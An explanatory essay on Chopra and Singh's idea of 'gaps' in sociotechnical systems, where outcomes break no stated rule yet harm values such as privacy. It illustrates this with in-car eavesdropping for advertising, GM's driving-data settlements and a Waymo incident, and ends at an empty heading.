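# When a system breaks no rule but conflicts with privacy or other values

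## Values, norms and outcomes

A sociotechnical system consists of people and organisations, and the software and devices that act for them, all subject to shared norms. A hospital is one, with its staff, patients and records software; so is road transport, with its drivers, vehicles, insurers and licensing authorities. Such a system can fail even when everyone follows the rules. *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (Chopra and Singh, 2018) describes a hypothetical car manufacturer that monitors what passengers talk about and uses the information to target advertisements. No norm specified for this system forbids the practice, but it conflicts with the passengers' privacy.

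An outcome is a gap if it violates no specified norm but conflicts with a value that a stakeholder has stated. Each of these terms needs a precise definition before anyone can decide whether a given case is a gap.

### People, values and rules

Chopra and Singh divide a sociotechnical system into social entities (people and organisations) and technical entities (software and equipment). In the course slides *Norms and Organizations*, Singh (2025) calls the whole system a microsociety. A driving program is only part of such a system, which also includes the cars, their other software, and the owners, makers, garages, insurers and regulators who deal with one another through and about cars.

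A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the system's specification or operation. In *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) reserve the word principal for a stakeholder who makes decisions within the system. When a hospital transfers a patient, the nurse and the physician are principals, but the patient generally is not. A library has a stake in whether its readers' phones ring, although it takes no part in the calls. Stakeholders who make no decisions are easy to overlook when others draw up the rules, and for Chopra and Singh, good design includes trying to find and consult them all.

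A value is something a stakeholder holds to be good and wants the system to promote. In the driverless transport system that Chopra and Singh imagine, the values include the comfort and well-being of owners and passengers, their privacy, economic sustainability and speed. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, draw on social science to describe values as abstract goals that people carry from one situation to the next, whereas norms attach to particular settings and roles. Equality, for example, is a value, while the expectation that people disclose their sources is a norm. Chopra and Singh have the stakeholders deliberate over their norms because values do not determine them, so two groups with the same values could still adopt different norms.

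A specified norm, or rule, is a norm in force in the system that sets out what a party must, may or must not do. In *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, Singh gives every norm five parts: a subject, the party on whom the norm is focused; an object, the party with respect to whom it arises; an organisation within which it holds; an antecedent, the condition that brings it into force; and a consequent, the act or state at issue. Chopra and Singh build their transport system from four kinds of norm.

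A commitment binds its subject to bring something about. A researcher who borrows an instrument commits to returning it within an hour of the owner's request, and she violates the commitment if the owner asks for it and she doesn't return it in that time. In the transport system, the manufacturer promises the car's owner that it will apply all mandated software updates.

An authorisation permits an act under a condition. If the instrument's owner authorises a colleague to use it between seven and nine in the evening, using it at ten is a violation. A prohibition forbids an act. In *Noe* (2021), a paper on how norms emerge among software agents, a grocery-store manager prohibits a customer from jumping the queue. The regulator in the transport system likewise prohibits owners from operating a car that lacks a certificate of roadworthiness.

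Power, the least familiar of the four, is the ability to change the norms between parties, usually just by declaring the change. In Singh's example, a system administrator has the power to admit people to an organisation by creating their accounts. If the organisation prohibits her from doing so without the membership department's approval and she does it anyway, the new member is still admitted, but she has violated the prohibition because she had the power without permission to use it. In the transport system, a safety device disables a car that has run for more than an hour without certification, but the car's owner has the power to override the device by declaring an emergency.

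An outcome is the state of the system that results from the events in it, such as completed trips, installed updates and logged crashes. It does not include anyone's intentions, but it may include effects that no party foresaw.

### Which norms count

The word "norm" can mean a standard for what people ought to do (a prescriptive norm) or a pattern in what they usually do (a descriptive norm), and the two are easily confused. Chopra and Singh take the distinction from social psychology, where *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) showed that the two kinds of norm can conflict. The experimenters left handbills on the windscreens of 139 visitors to a hospital. In a car park they had strewn with litter, 41 per cent of visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 11 per cent in a clean one, although the social rule against littering was the same in both. When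 an accomplice first dropped a handbill in front of the visitor, which drew attention to the state of the floor, the figures were 54 per cent in the littered car park and 6 per cent in the clean one. A 2021 replication, summarised in FORRT's *Social Norms*, again found that clean or dirty surroundings affected littering. It also found that a single piece of litter can lead people to litter, whereas Cialdini and his colleagues had predicted that one piece in a clean place would discourage them.

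Chopra and Singh always use "the norms of a system" to mean its prescriptive norms. What people habitually do belongs with the outcomes, because it summarizes events over some period. A practice can therefore be common in an industry whether or not the system's norms allow it.

Prescriptive norms need not be written down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives as examples how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022), which is in the same tradition as Chopra and Singh's work, counts both everyday social norms and legal constructs as norms. When the word is used this broadly, it is hard to defend the claim that a practice people resent violates no norm, because the practice will nearly always conflict with somebody's unwritten expectation. The claim can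 be checked once somebody specifies which norms are in force in a given system on a given date. Chopra and Singh accordingly claim only that their manufacturer violates no specified norm. It may still break a social norm, which is an expectation about conduct that people share whether or not any rule records it.

Even when the set of norms is stated, people can disagree about what it covers. Chopra and Singh rework an example from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a lender's software uses no racial criterion and yet turns down worthy black applicants. In their version, the regulator finds that the lender has violated no fair-lending norm, but that its results, taken together, conflict with non-discrimination norms that the law codifies. Those findings are consistent only if the written norms apply to the criteria a lender uses and not to the overall results of its decisions.

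### Four cases

Assessing any outcome means asking whether the parties followed the specified norms and whether the result serves or harms the values that stakeholders have stated.

| | Stated values served | Stated values harmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Specified norms kept** | A manufacturer installs a mandated update and the car becomes safer. | The gap: a manufacturer listens to passengers in order to target advertisements. |
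| **Specified norms broken** | A nurse gives a controlled drug without a prescription and saves a dying patient. | A regulator has committed to monitoring incidents, but its sensors fail in bad weather. |

Chopra and Singh use the example of a nurse to argue that a penalty is no substitute for an explanation. The nurse's patient is flat-lining, but he risks his bonus if he gives a drug without a physician's order. If he gives it, he is still accountable for breaking the prohibition, but he may also be praised for doing so.

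Designers can prevent some violations, but not all, by building rules into software. Singh points out that participants also act outside the system, where its software cannot control them, and a software rule would not keep the regulator's sensors working in a storm. Singh's slides describe a car insurer that wants to approve any replacement part costing more than $500. Software could block the mechanic's order until the insurer approves it, or the parties could state the requirement as a norm, leaving the mechanic able to break it and be held accountable. Blocking prevents any breach that would pass through the software, but it also stops an urgent order that everyone might later have endorsed. It does not close the gap between norms and values, because the software enforces only the norms that were specified.

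When somebody breaks a rule, others can cite that rule to hold them accountable. When there is a gap in the norms, no specified norm supports the complaint, but Chopra and Singh hold that some principal should still be accountable for a questionable outcome.

Clashes between norms and clashes between values both differ from gaps. Variations on a case from Singh, in *Engineering Ethical Multiagent Systems*, illustrate the differences. Frank has committed to sharing his location with his mother, Grace, and he is visiting his aunt Hope in New York. Grace cares about Frank's safety and Hope about her own privacy, so their values clash, and they would clash even if Frank had promised nothing. If Hope has prohibited Frank from revealing where she lives, two norms also clash, and Frank will violate one of them whatever he does. If there is no such prohibition and Frank keeps his promise, there is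 a gap, because he has violated nothing but Hope's privacy has suffered. A gap can therefore arise from a clash of values. Frank's commitment required the act that did the harm, so gaps are not confined to conduct that the rules overlook.

### When a system counts as ethical

Chopra and Singh offer a test for the system as a whole, which they label Definition 1. Take a system S, a time t and a set of values V. S is ethical at t, as judged by V, if and only if the outcomes of S at that time align with V. In symbols, which are not theirs:

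Ethical(S, t, V) ⇔ Align(O(S, t), V)

where O(S, t) stands for the outcomes of S at t. The norms of S appear nowhere in the condition. Harm to the values in V counts against the system whether or not anyone broke a rule, and a breach that leaves those values intact does not.

This is slightly at odds with another of their claims, that the norms of a system are its ethics for all practical purposes. Their reason is that people can act on norms. A driving school, for example, teaches its pupils to keep their hands on the wheel, not how to resolve grand moral dilemmas. The two claims are compatible if individuals use norms to guide their actions and we judge the whole system by its outcomes. Chopra and Singh take this approach to Jean Valjean, who steals bread in *Les Misérables* to feed his sister's family. They don't judge the theft, but they fault the society that left him to choose between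 stealing and letting the family starve.

The verdict also depends on whose values V represents, which may be the system's own or another system's. Two systems may each be ethical by their own values and unethical by the other's. Singh later calls the definition relativist and restates it with "value preferences" in place of values, so that V can rank values as well as list them. A slave society might pass the test under the slaveholders' values and would fail it under those of the enslaved. This is a drawback, because Definition 1 gives no reason to prefer either verdict, and whoever applies it has to argue for a choice of V on other grounds.

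Values and outcomes both change over time. An ethical system may become unethical when poor governance lets the two diverge, and an unethical one may recover. Chopra and Singh point to how far norms on slavery, women's rights and gay rights have shifted in two centuries. Values and outcomes can therefore diverge without any change in conduct, if people come to value something that the existing rules never protected.

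### What "align" leaves open

The judgement then depends on the meaning of "align", which Chopra and Singh do not define exactly. Elsewhere they describe adaptation as minimising the deviation between values, norms and outcomes, and they anticipate tools that would help stakeholders understand the "distance" between norms and outcomes. Deviation and distance are matters of degree, but Definition 1 gives a yes-or-no answer, and Chopra and Singh set no threshold for it. They also do not say whether harm to one passenger is enough to put an outcome out of alignment or whether the harm has to show in the aggregate.

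Conflict within V is a harder problem. Murukannaiah and colleagues contrast an egalitarian posture, which minimises disparity in how far stakeholders get what they prefer, with a utilitarian one, which maximises total welfare whatever the disparity. Definition 1 is compatible with either. The weights also matter, as Singh's figures for Frank's visit show. One of his scores adds up how far each of Frank's and Hope's values falls short of its best attainable level, counting Hope's privacy three times. Sharing with Grace alone then does best, with a shortfall of 3.0 against 3.5 for sharing with everyone. If Hope's privacy counts only once, like the other values, the shortfall for sharing with everyone drops to 1.5, while the shortfall for sharing with Grace alone stays at 3.0. The change in weight alone reverses the order.

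Other writers on alignment are no more exact. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 articles on making AI systems act according to human values, and found the definitions diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Their search stopped at November 2023. Dönmez and Falenska found a similar problem in language-processing research from 2022 to 2025. Annotators labelled what each of 281 papers was trying to align, and the most frequent label was "underspecified". The annotators worked from titles and abstracts, so some of the full papers may be clearer. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly warns that "sociotechnical alignment" could become an umbrella term of little use for making concrete design choices.

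Recognising a gap requires less than applying Definition 1, because nobody has to weigh all the values together or set a threshold for the whole system. It is enough that everyone kept the specified norms and that the outcome conflicts with one value that one stakeholder has stated. Some gaps will therefore be trade-offs that the stakeholders would accept. Hope, for example, might decide that it is acceptable for Frank's mother to know where he is.

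## A car that listens to its passengers

Chopra and Singh give their driverless transport system a single entry for privacy, which combines two norms, an authorisation and a prohibition. The owner of a car authorises its manufacturer to record operational information, and the manufacturer may not share that information with third parties without consent. Chopra and Singh do not define "operational information", although the phrase would naturally cover speed, braking, battery charge, position and software faults. They also do not say whose consent is needed, though the owner is the only party they mention besides the manufacturer.

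### One ride

Suppose an owner has hired out her driverless car for the afternoon. Two passengers take it to a station, and on the way one tells the other that her knee hurts and she may need a physiotherapist. Chopra and Singh describe such listening in one sentence and don't divide it into steps, but a manufacturer that wanted to sell advertising based on this remark would have to do roughly four things.

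| Step | What the manufacturer does | Nearest norm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Picks up the conversation by microphone and transcribes it | The authorisation to record operational information | Probably outside the authorisation, but no norm forbids it |
| Extraction | Runs software that labels the ride "knee pain" | None: the norms concern recording and sharing | No violation |
| Selection | Matches the label to a clinic's advertisement that it already holds | The prohibition on sharing | No violation, because the label stays with the manufacturer |
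| Display | Shows the advertisement on the cabin screen | None | No violation |

By the time the passengers get out, a clinic has paid for its advertisement, and a company that neither passenger was speaking to has a record of one passenger's bad knee. Nobody has broken a rule, but the system's stakeholders value passengers' privacy, so the outcome is a gap.

Whether the prohibition on sharing applies to the selection step depends on how the manufacturer builds its advertising system. If it auctions the screen space and tells bidders what the passengers are discussing, information leaves the company and the prohibition may apply. If it matches advertisements to conversations itself, the prohibition does not apply, although information may still leak. A clinic that has paid to reach only people who talk about knee pain can infer that anyone who answers the advertisement has talked about it.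 The norm is too brief to settle whether that inference counts as sharing.

### Speech, use and the passenger

Neither norm mentions speech. An authorisation to record one kind of information rules out recording other kinds only if another rule forbids unauthorised recording. In Singh's example of the borrowed instrument, using it outside the authorised hours is a violation because of an assumed rule that nobody may use it without authorisation. If the transport system had a similar rule, under which the manufacturer could record only what the owner had authorised, capturing the conversation would break it and there would be no gap. Chopra and Singh's claim that the listening violates nothing therefore holds only if there is no such rule. In that case, the manufacturer has only a weak permission to record speech, meaning that the act is permitted merely because no norm forbids it.

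A manufacturer could argue instead that speech is operational information, because passengers give the car spoken commands and the microphone has to be on to catch them. Its weak permission would then become a strong one, meaning one that a norm expressly grants, but the prohibition on sharing would also apply to the recordings. If speech is not operational, that prohibition does not cover it, and the manufacturer could sell the transcripts. The advertising scheme breaks no rule on either reading, since it only requires the company to record speech and use it internally.

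The norms also place no limit on how the manufacturer itself uses the information. They govern only how it gets the information and whether it passes it on. A manufacturer could record a cabin in the same way to diagnose a faulty microphone or to sell advertisements, and only the later use would differ. Privacy lawyers call the missing rule purpose limitation. It bars a company that collects data for one purpose from using them for an unrelated one.

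Passengers have no say in the owner's authorisation. This may matter little in a family car, because the owner is often driving and the passengers can complain to her. But a hired car may belong to a company, which leaves no owner in the car to complain to. If that company also runs the recording software, it is authorising its own recording.

Closing one of these gaps leaves the others open. If the stakeholders extend the norms to speech, the manufacturer can still use what passengers say. If they limit that use to purposes the owner approves, the owner can give up the passengers' privacy by approving advertising in return for a discount. And if they require the passengers' consent but only for operational information, the manufacturer can argue that conversation isn't operational information.

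### The law on recording in cars

Chopra and Singh's manufacturer breaks no norm partly because the system has so few norms. A real manufacturer is subject to recording law, consumer law and its own promises, and would have trouble doing the same thing lawfully in the United States or the European Union without asking anyone.

The US federal Wiretap Act forbids using a device to intercept a conversation when the speakers can justifiably expect that nobody is doing so. The prohibition generally does not apply if one party to the conversation has consented. A car manufacturer is not a party to a conversation between two passengers, so it would need consent from at least one of them, or circumstances, such as a prominent notice, in which they could not justifiably expect privacy. Most states also accept one person's consent, but a minority, including California and Washington, require everyone's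 consent for at least some private conversations. Under either approach, the car owner's permission is not enough if the owner takes no part in the conversation. Where one person's consent is enough, a passenger who accepts a ride app's terms can consent to the interception of a conversation with a companion who has never seen those terms.

A company's later use of the data falls mostly under other rules. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the states have similar statutes. Some states have also passed general privacy laws. According to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), since 2023 the California Consumer Privacy Act has included purpose limitation and a duty of data minimisation, which restricts how much data a business collects and how long it keeps it.

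In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as written, addresses all three holes. It protects the person the data is about, whoever owns the car. A recording of an identifiable passenger's voice is personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for each purpose, including internal ones. A remark about a bad knee is also health data, which a company may process only on narrower grounds, such as explicit consent. The owner cannot give that consent for an adult passenger.

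The law is less settled for sensors that estimate mood or alertness. McStay and Urquhart (2022), in *In cars (are we really safest of all?)*, interviewed 13 experts on cabin sensing between March and July 2020. One of them, privacy specialist Ann Cavoukian, compared information about emotions to health information and wanted the strongest protection for it. The EU's AI Act, still a proposal when McStay and Urquhart wrote, now bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical and safety purposes. The exception matters in vehicles because developers usually justify such systems as a way to catch drowsy or distracted drivers.

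### From safety sensors to advertising

Manufacturers have a safety reason to put sensors in the cabin, but they can then use those sensors for other purposes. McStay and Urquhart list Ford, Audi, Toyota and Volkswagen among the carmakers that have deployed systems to track emotion or related states, both to assist with safety and to personalise the ride. In 2018 the facial-coding company Affectiva and the speech company Nuance promoted a car assistant that would judge occupants' states of mind from their faces and voices. General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would bring Google's Gemini, a conversational AI system, to its cars from 2026. A manufacturer has a legitimate reason to process speech for this kind of assistant, but whether it may then use that speech for advertising is again a question of purpose limitation.

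Developers often answer privacy worries by promising that data will stay in the car. Many of McStay and Urquhart's interviewees doubted the promise, and Cavoukian expected personal information to leave connected vehicles without the consent of the people concerned. Even if a manufacturer kept the promise, software running offline in the car could transcribe the remark about the knee, match it to a stored advertisement and delete the transcript. The manufacturer would have no record of the conversation, but the passengers would still find the car responding to something they had said to each other. Another interviewee, the standards developer Ken Bell, would ask whom the system benefits. He distinguishes "nudging", which helps the person being sensed, from "sludging", which manipulates that person for the system owner's ends.

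The closest example from a real carmaker to Chopra and Singh's is a patent application by Ford, filed on 23 February 2023 and published on 29 August 2024, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Ad Ons*. According to The Record's *Ford seeks patent for tech that listens to driver conversations*, Ford describes a controller that monitors conversations in the car for words that may reveal where the occupants are going. It would combine these with the car's location, speed, past journeys and predicted route to choose suitable advertisements, for instance for people on their way to buy groceries. Ford wrote that the system would offer "maximum opportunity for ad-based monetization", but did not describe how it would protect the data.

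Speech would also affect when and how the system advertised. Fortune (2024) quotes a passage in which Ford proposes showing more advertisements when nobody is talking, because a high number may annoy people who are deep in conversation. The system could use visual advertisements while people talked and audio ones when they were silent. Ford was therefore proposing to use speech partly to make advertising less intrusive, which would have required monitoring the cabin throughout the trip.

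Ford replied that applying for patents is a normal part of business and that an application does not indicate its plans. It later added that it would always put the customer first. The first point is fair, because companies often file applications to keep an idea from competitors and never build the product. There is no evidence that Ford put this system in any car, so there is no outcome to assess, and therefore no gap or violation. The application does show that the hypothetical is not far-fetched, because five years after Chopra and Singh published, a carmaker thought the idea worth protecting and expected to implement it with software alone.

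### Lawful streaming and stored messages

The best real example of an outcome close to a gap comes from St. Louis, Missouri. In July 2018 the St. Louis Post-Dispatch reported that a ride-hail driver there had broadcast hundreds of Uber and Lyft passengers live on Twitch, a video-streaming site, mostly without their knowledge. Viewers commented on the passengers and could sometimes learn their names or see where they lived. Missouri allows people to record conversations they take part in without telling anyone else, and Uber first responded by pointing out that recording passengers was not illegal there. After the story spread, both companies dropped the driver.

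On the usual reading, Missouri's recording law left a gap here. It requires consent to the recording, which the driver could give himself, but the passengers were upset about the broadcast. His position was weaker when passengers talked only to each other, because a driver who overhears a conversation is arguably not a party to it. Uber, however, said the conduct was out of line with its community guidelines, which would make it a violation of the company's own rules, though the standard was loosely worded and Uber invoked it only after the publicity.

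In October 2023, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Jones v. Ford Motor Company* because the plaintiffs had not alleged the kind of injury they needed to sue, not because the law lacked a rule against recording private communications. They alleged that the infotainment systems in Ford vehicles copied text messages and call logs from any connected phone and kept them where the owner could neither read nor delete them. Washington State's privacy act forbids intercepting or recording private communications without the consent of all participants, but a person can sue under it only for an injury to their business, person or reputation. The court held that an invasion of privacy was not by itself such an injury.

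The judges therefore did not decide whether Ford had broken the rule on recording. If the allegations were true and Ford had broken it, the plaintiffs had a rule on their side but no remedy. To them this may have seemed the same as having no rule, but a legislature would need to change only who may sue, not the rule on recording. The allegations also extend the problem beyond passengers, since a car may hold a copy of a text sent to its owner by a friend in another city who has no dealings with the car.

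### General Motors and driving data

The largest case to date concerns driving data rather than speech. From 2016 to 2024, General Motors (GM) enrolled millions of drivers in Smart Driver, a feature of its OnStar connected-car service that it promoted as a way to improve their driving. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, alleged that the sign-up process was misleading. The FTC said GM collected the precise location of some cars every three seconds, along with each instance of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. GM sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on individuals, and insurers used those files to set rates and deny coverage. One customer complained that they had signed up so that OnStar could track their car, and that nobody had mentioned reporting to a third party.

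GM's alleged conduct would have violated Chopra and Singh's short norm, so even a system with only one entry for privacy would have had a rule against it. Driving data are operational information on any reading, the agencies are third parties and, according to the FTC, GM did not have proper consent.

It also allegedly violated several rules. The FTC brought its case under Section 5. California sued under its privacy act and its unfair competition law, alleging that between 2020 and 2024 GM sold the data of hundreds of thousands of Californians to two brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis. GM had stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell driving or location data, and its internal compliance programme required it to tell customers who might receive their information. GM paid $12.75 million in May 2026 to settle, without admitting liability, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's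 *General Motors to Pay $12.75M to Settle California Consumer Protection Lawsuit* (2026).

The other states followed on 29 October 2026, when GM agreed to pay $220 million to 35 states and the District of Columbia. The settlement concerned the data of nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. The Oregon Attorney General's *Oregon wins $10M in driver data case* (2026) describes dealership staff who earned bonuses for enrolments and allegedly accepted the terms on customers' behalf. GM's app also showed more than 370,000 drivers as not enrolled when they were. *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) quotes GM's reply that the agreement concerns a product it ended in 2024 and reinforces steps it has already taken. Texas was still pursuing a separate suit. None of these settlements is a court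 finding that GM broke the law, but the allegations rest on written rules and specific promises.

Oregon's part in the case shows that whether GM broke a rule depends heavily on which rules one consults. The state's privacy act took effect in July 2024, after GM had ended the programme, so it would not have covered most of what GM did. Oregon relied instead on its long-standing Unlawful Trade Practices Act, a general law against misleading consumers. That law could apply because GM had made promises and allegedly broken them. If GM had promised nothing and kept the data for its own use, a claim of deception would have been harder to make.

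California's purpose limitation is the more important rule in that situation. The state alleged that GM kept driving data long after it needed them to run OnStar and then used them for a new purpose. This was the first time the California Attorney General had enforced the duty of data minimisation. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) advises companies to expect California to enforce both principles, but warns against reading too much into one settlement on clear facts. It suggests watching whether minimisation is the main claim in the next few cases or only a supplement to complaints about poor notice.

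California's investigators also found that the sales had probably not raised any Californian's premium, because state law bars insurers from using driving data to set rates. Their case still went ahead, and California could obtain penalties even though the loss of privacy had cost its drivers no money. The *Jones* plaintiffs in Washington, by contrast, lost because they could not sue over a loss of privacy alone.

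The settlements add rules for GM that differ in detail. The FTC order, which MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026) dates to 14 January 2026, bars GM from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years and imposes consent requirements for twenty. The states' agreement allows such sharing if the driver expressly consents. It also treats a customer who ignores an enrolment notice for ten days as having declined OnStar, according to Sheppard's *GM’s $220 Million Multistate Privacy Settlement Follows FTC And California Actions* (2026). Under the California terms, as White & Case's *California announces landmark US $12.75 million CCPA settlement with General Motors* explains, GM needs separate consent for each unrelated feature that uses driving data. A similar rule for speech would prevent a manufacturer from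 treating agreement to voice commands as agreement to advertising. But the California and multistate terms cover driving and location data and rely on the consent of drivers and customers, so they would not clearly protect the passenger with the bad knee.

### Robotaxis

A driverless taxi shows the passenger's position clearly, because the rider has no connection with the car beyond the trip. On 6 July 2026, two 15-year-olds were riding through San Mateo, California, in a taxi operated by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company. Police allege that they were drinking and firing water beads from a toy gun out of the window. According to FindLaw, Waymo's system flagged the behaviour, and an employee watching the live camera feeds contacted the police. The Next Web's *A Waymo called the cops on two teens* (2026) reports that the cabin cameras had picked up what looked like a real firearm,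 and that officers met the car with weapons drawn. They detained the teenagers but did not arrest them.

Accounts differ on whether the two were free to leave. In NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026), a police spokesperson said they had every right to get out before officers arrived. Stumpf writes in *Don't Get Too Rowdy In A Waymo, Kids* that Waymo's operations team worked with the authorities to trick them into staying by claiming the car was having a problem. If he is right, the company helped deceive its passengers as well as passing on what its cameras had recorded.

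None of the experts NPR interviewed identified a rule that Waymo had broken. Alessandro Acquisti of MIT pointed out that laws on duties to report or protect already apply to carriers like Waymo. He worried that companies might use these duties as a pretext for collecting data indiscriminately, and he doubted that passengers understand how a company will use the recordings. Irina Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, considered the matter a grey area because being alone in a car makes people think it is private. The security researcher Bruce Schneier was less troubled, and compared the cameras to a taxi driver glancing in the rear-view mirror.

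They disagree about a social norm that has not yet formed, in a service that began in 2018. On the facts reported, the incident is best described as a gap that many people would accept. It reduced the riders' privacy, which some stakeholders plainly value, but it helped protect people in the street who might have been facing a gun. Safety is a weaker justification for routinely recording riders who do nothing wrong. *Driverless Waymo Car Calls Calif. Police on Teens Accused of Drinking* reports that company staff can review cabin footage and, in urgent situations, watch it live. Schneier's comparison fits the live view better than the stored footage, because a driver's glance leaves no recording.

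Chopra and Singh's norm would give an odd result here. A robotaxi operator could reasonably classify cabin video as operational information, because it needs to know what is happening in a car with no driver. The police are a third party, and the teenagers had presumably not consented to the call. Reporting an apparent shooting would then violate the prohibition on sharing, but listening to the same two riders to sell them something would not. The FTC faced a similar problem when it drafted GM's order, and it let GM give a car's location to emergency responders without consent.

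## Why written rules cover less than the values behind them

In Chopra and Singh's transport system, a norm would let a robotaxi operator eavesdrop for advertising but not report an apparent shooting. Nobody who valued both privacy and safety would choose such a norm. Rules fall short of values in this way because people lose part of a value when they turn it into rules, and the cases left out then depend on a default that they may never have discussed.

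### From values to requirements

The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy in 2013 to help engineers translate values into design requirements systematically. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes its three levels, from top to bottom: values, norms that state what respecting a value means in a particular context, and design requirements specific enough to build to. One example from the 2013 paper, according to Delft Design for Values (2018), is chicken husbandry. The value is animal welfare, one norm is that hens should have enough living space, and a requirement states how much. EU law, for instance, requires at least 750 square centimetres of cage for each caged hen.

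Neither step down the hierarchy is deductive, because each needs a premise that the level above doesn't contain. Getting from "welfare" to "living space" requires knowing something about hens, and getting from "enough living space" to 750 square centimetres requires deciding how much is enough. A second engineer who adds different premises may arrive at 1,000 square centimetres without making an error in logic.

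Designers can also read the hierarchy upwards by asking what purpose each requirement serves. This exposes pointless requirements, but not missing ones. Even if every requirement serves a given value, a system can meet them all and still conflict with that value. To rule out such gaps, designers would need the much stronger guarantee that every outcome satisfying the requirements also respects the value.

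### Two sets of rules from one value

People have to decide what privacy is before they can derive norms from it. Van de Poel finds at least three conceptions in the literature. The first is secrecy, meaning that others do not know the information about a person. The second is control, meaning that a person decides what she shares, with whom and for what purposes. The third is contextual integrity, meaning that information should flow in line with the norms of its context, so a patient's data may go to her doctor but not to her employer. He shows how these would change the design of a health app. Designers aiming for secrecy would collect little data and delete it early. Designers aiming for control would need a database of users' choices and an interface for revising them. Designers aiming for contextual integrity would have to establish the norms of data sharing beforehand and build them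 into the app.

The same exercise works for the driverless car. One group of stakeholders might start from secrecy and adopt the norm that nobody should learn more about the occupants than the ride requires. It would therefore require the car to process voice commands on board, delete the audio within a minute and keep no names in its trip log. Another group might start from control and adopt the norm that each occupant decides what the manufacturer may learn. It would therefore require the car to ask every occupant before recording anything, store the answers and let people change them.

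Both groups can trace all of their rules back to privacy, yet each set of rules allows something the other forbids. The control rules allow the manufacturer to use a passenger's conversation for advertising if she agrees to it in return for a cheaper ride, but the secrecy rules do not. If the car briefly records the cabin to interpret a command, without asking everyone present, it breaks the control rules but not the secrecy rules.

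Each set also leaves gaps by its own standard. Requiring notice and consent is a natural way to specify control, but it gives people control only if they read the notices. Dehling and Sunyaev (2023), in *A Design Theory for Transparency of Information Privacy Practices*, cite a 2008 estimate that reading the privacy notice of each new website visited would take an American between 181 and 304 hours a year. A company can therefore comply fully with such a rule while most of its customers do not know what they have accepted.

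More careful drafting would help only up to a point. Dehling and Sunyaev compare privacy to an "incomplete requirements specification", in which the weight of each requirement differs from person to person and changes over time, and some requirements are unknown. They contrast privacy with an encryption algorithm, whose designers can state their goals in advance and optimise for them. Van de Poel uses Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera, as an example of a change in what privacy covers. People found the device intrusive even when it was not recording, so a rule against covert recording would not have met their complaint. Its designers therefore had to consider the privacy of physical space as well as of information.

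Bargaining between stakeholders can narrow the rules further. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect those of marginal ones. The car's privacy norm, which gives passengers no say, looks like such a compromise. Van de Poel also notes that stakeholders can agree on requirements while disagreeing about the values behind them. This is often the only way to get a rule adopted, but the disagreement is likely to return with the first case that the rule does not settle.

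There is also pressure to write only rules that somebody can check. Chopra and Singh want norms to be clear, or even objectively evaluable, so that parties don't dispute whether anyone has broken them. In *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010) translated into logic what two American statutes, HIPAA for health records and GLBA for financial ones, require of organisations that transmit personal information. The translation, with the legal text and explanations, ran to about 120 pages. It covered everything except the sections that make abstract demands, such as the passage in GLBA about standards "to ensure the security and confidentiality of customer records". They had good reason to leave these out, since no program could test a transmission against those words. But the GLBA passage was among the closest to a plain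 statement of the value of all those they considered, and anyone who relied on the formal version alone would miss it.

### Cases nobody foresaw

Even rules that translate values well cover only the cases their drafters thought of. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words have an "open texture": they clearly apply to some cases and leave others unsettled. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a child's electric toy car may or may not be one.

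Hart gave two reasons why better drafting cannot remove the problem. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts. Their aims are also partly unformed, because they have never had to choose in the cases they did not imagine. Those who banned vehicles wanted quiet in the park, but they had not considered how much quiet they would give up so that children could play with toy cars. Hart did not think this wholly regrettable, because a rule-maker who insists on settling everything in advance will decide some cases without understanding what is at stake, and people will be bound by those decisions.

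"Operational information" in the car's privacy norm has this open texture too, since spoken commands may or may not fall under it.

Economists describe a different shortfall, in which no wording covers the situation. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete because the parties cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting costs money, and courts cannot verify some of the facts a clause would depend on. The number of circumstances also grows very fast as details are added. If a ride varied in only 20 respects, each with two possibilities, a complete contract would have to cover 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million.

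Leaving a clause out can therefore be rational. A clause that costs c to write is worth writing only if pL is greater than c, where p is the probability of the contingency it covers and L is what that contingency would cost the parties. A one per cent chance of losing $100,000 does not justify $5,000 in legal fees. But L includes only losses to the people negotiating the contract. If the car's owner and manufacturer write it, a passenger's loss of privacy costs neither of them anything, so they have no financial reason to pay for a clause that protects her.

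Legal scholars add that incomplete contracts work as well as they do because courts supply implied terms and people fill in the rest from custom. A chauffeur's contract may not mention repeating what he overhears, but he knows he shouldn't sell it to a clinic, and his employer wouldn't expect to have to tell him. A program that matches phrases to advertisements uses such knowledge only if its designers build it in.

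### Weak and strong permission

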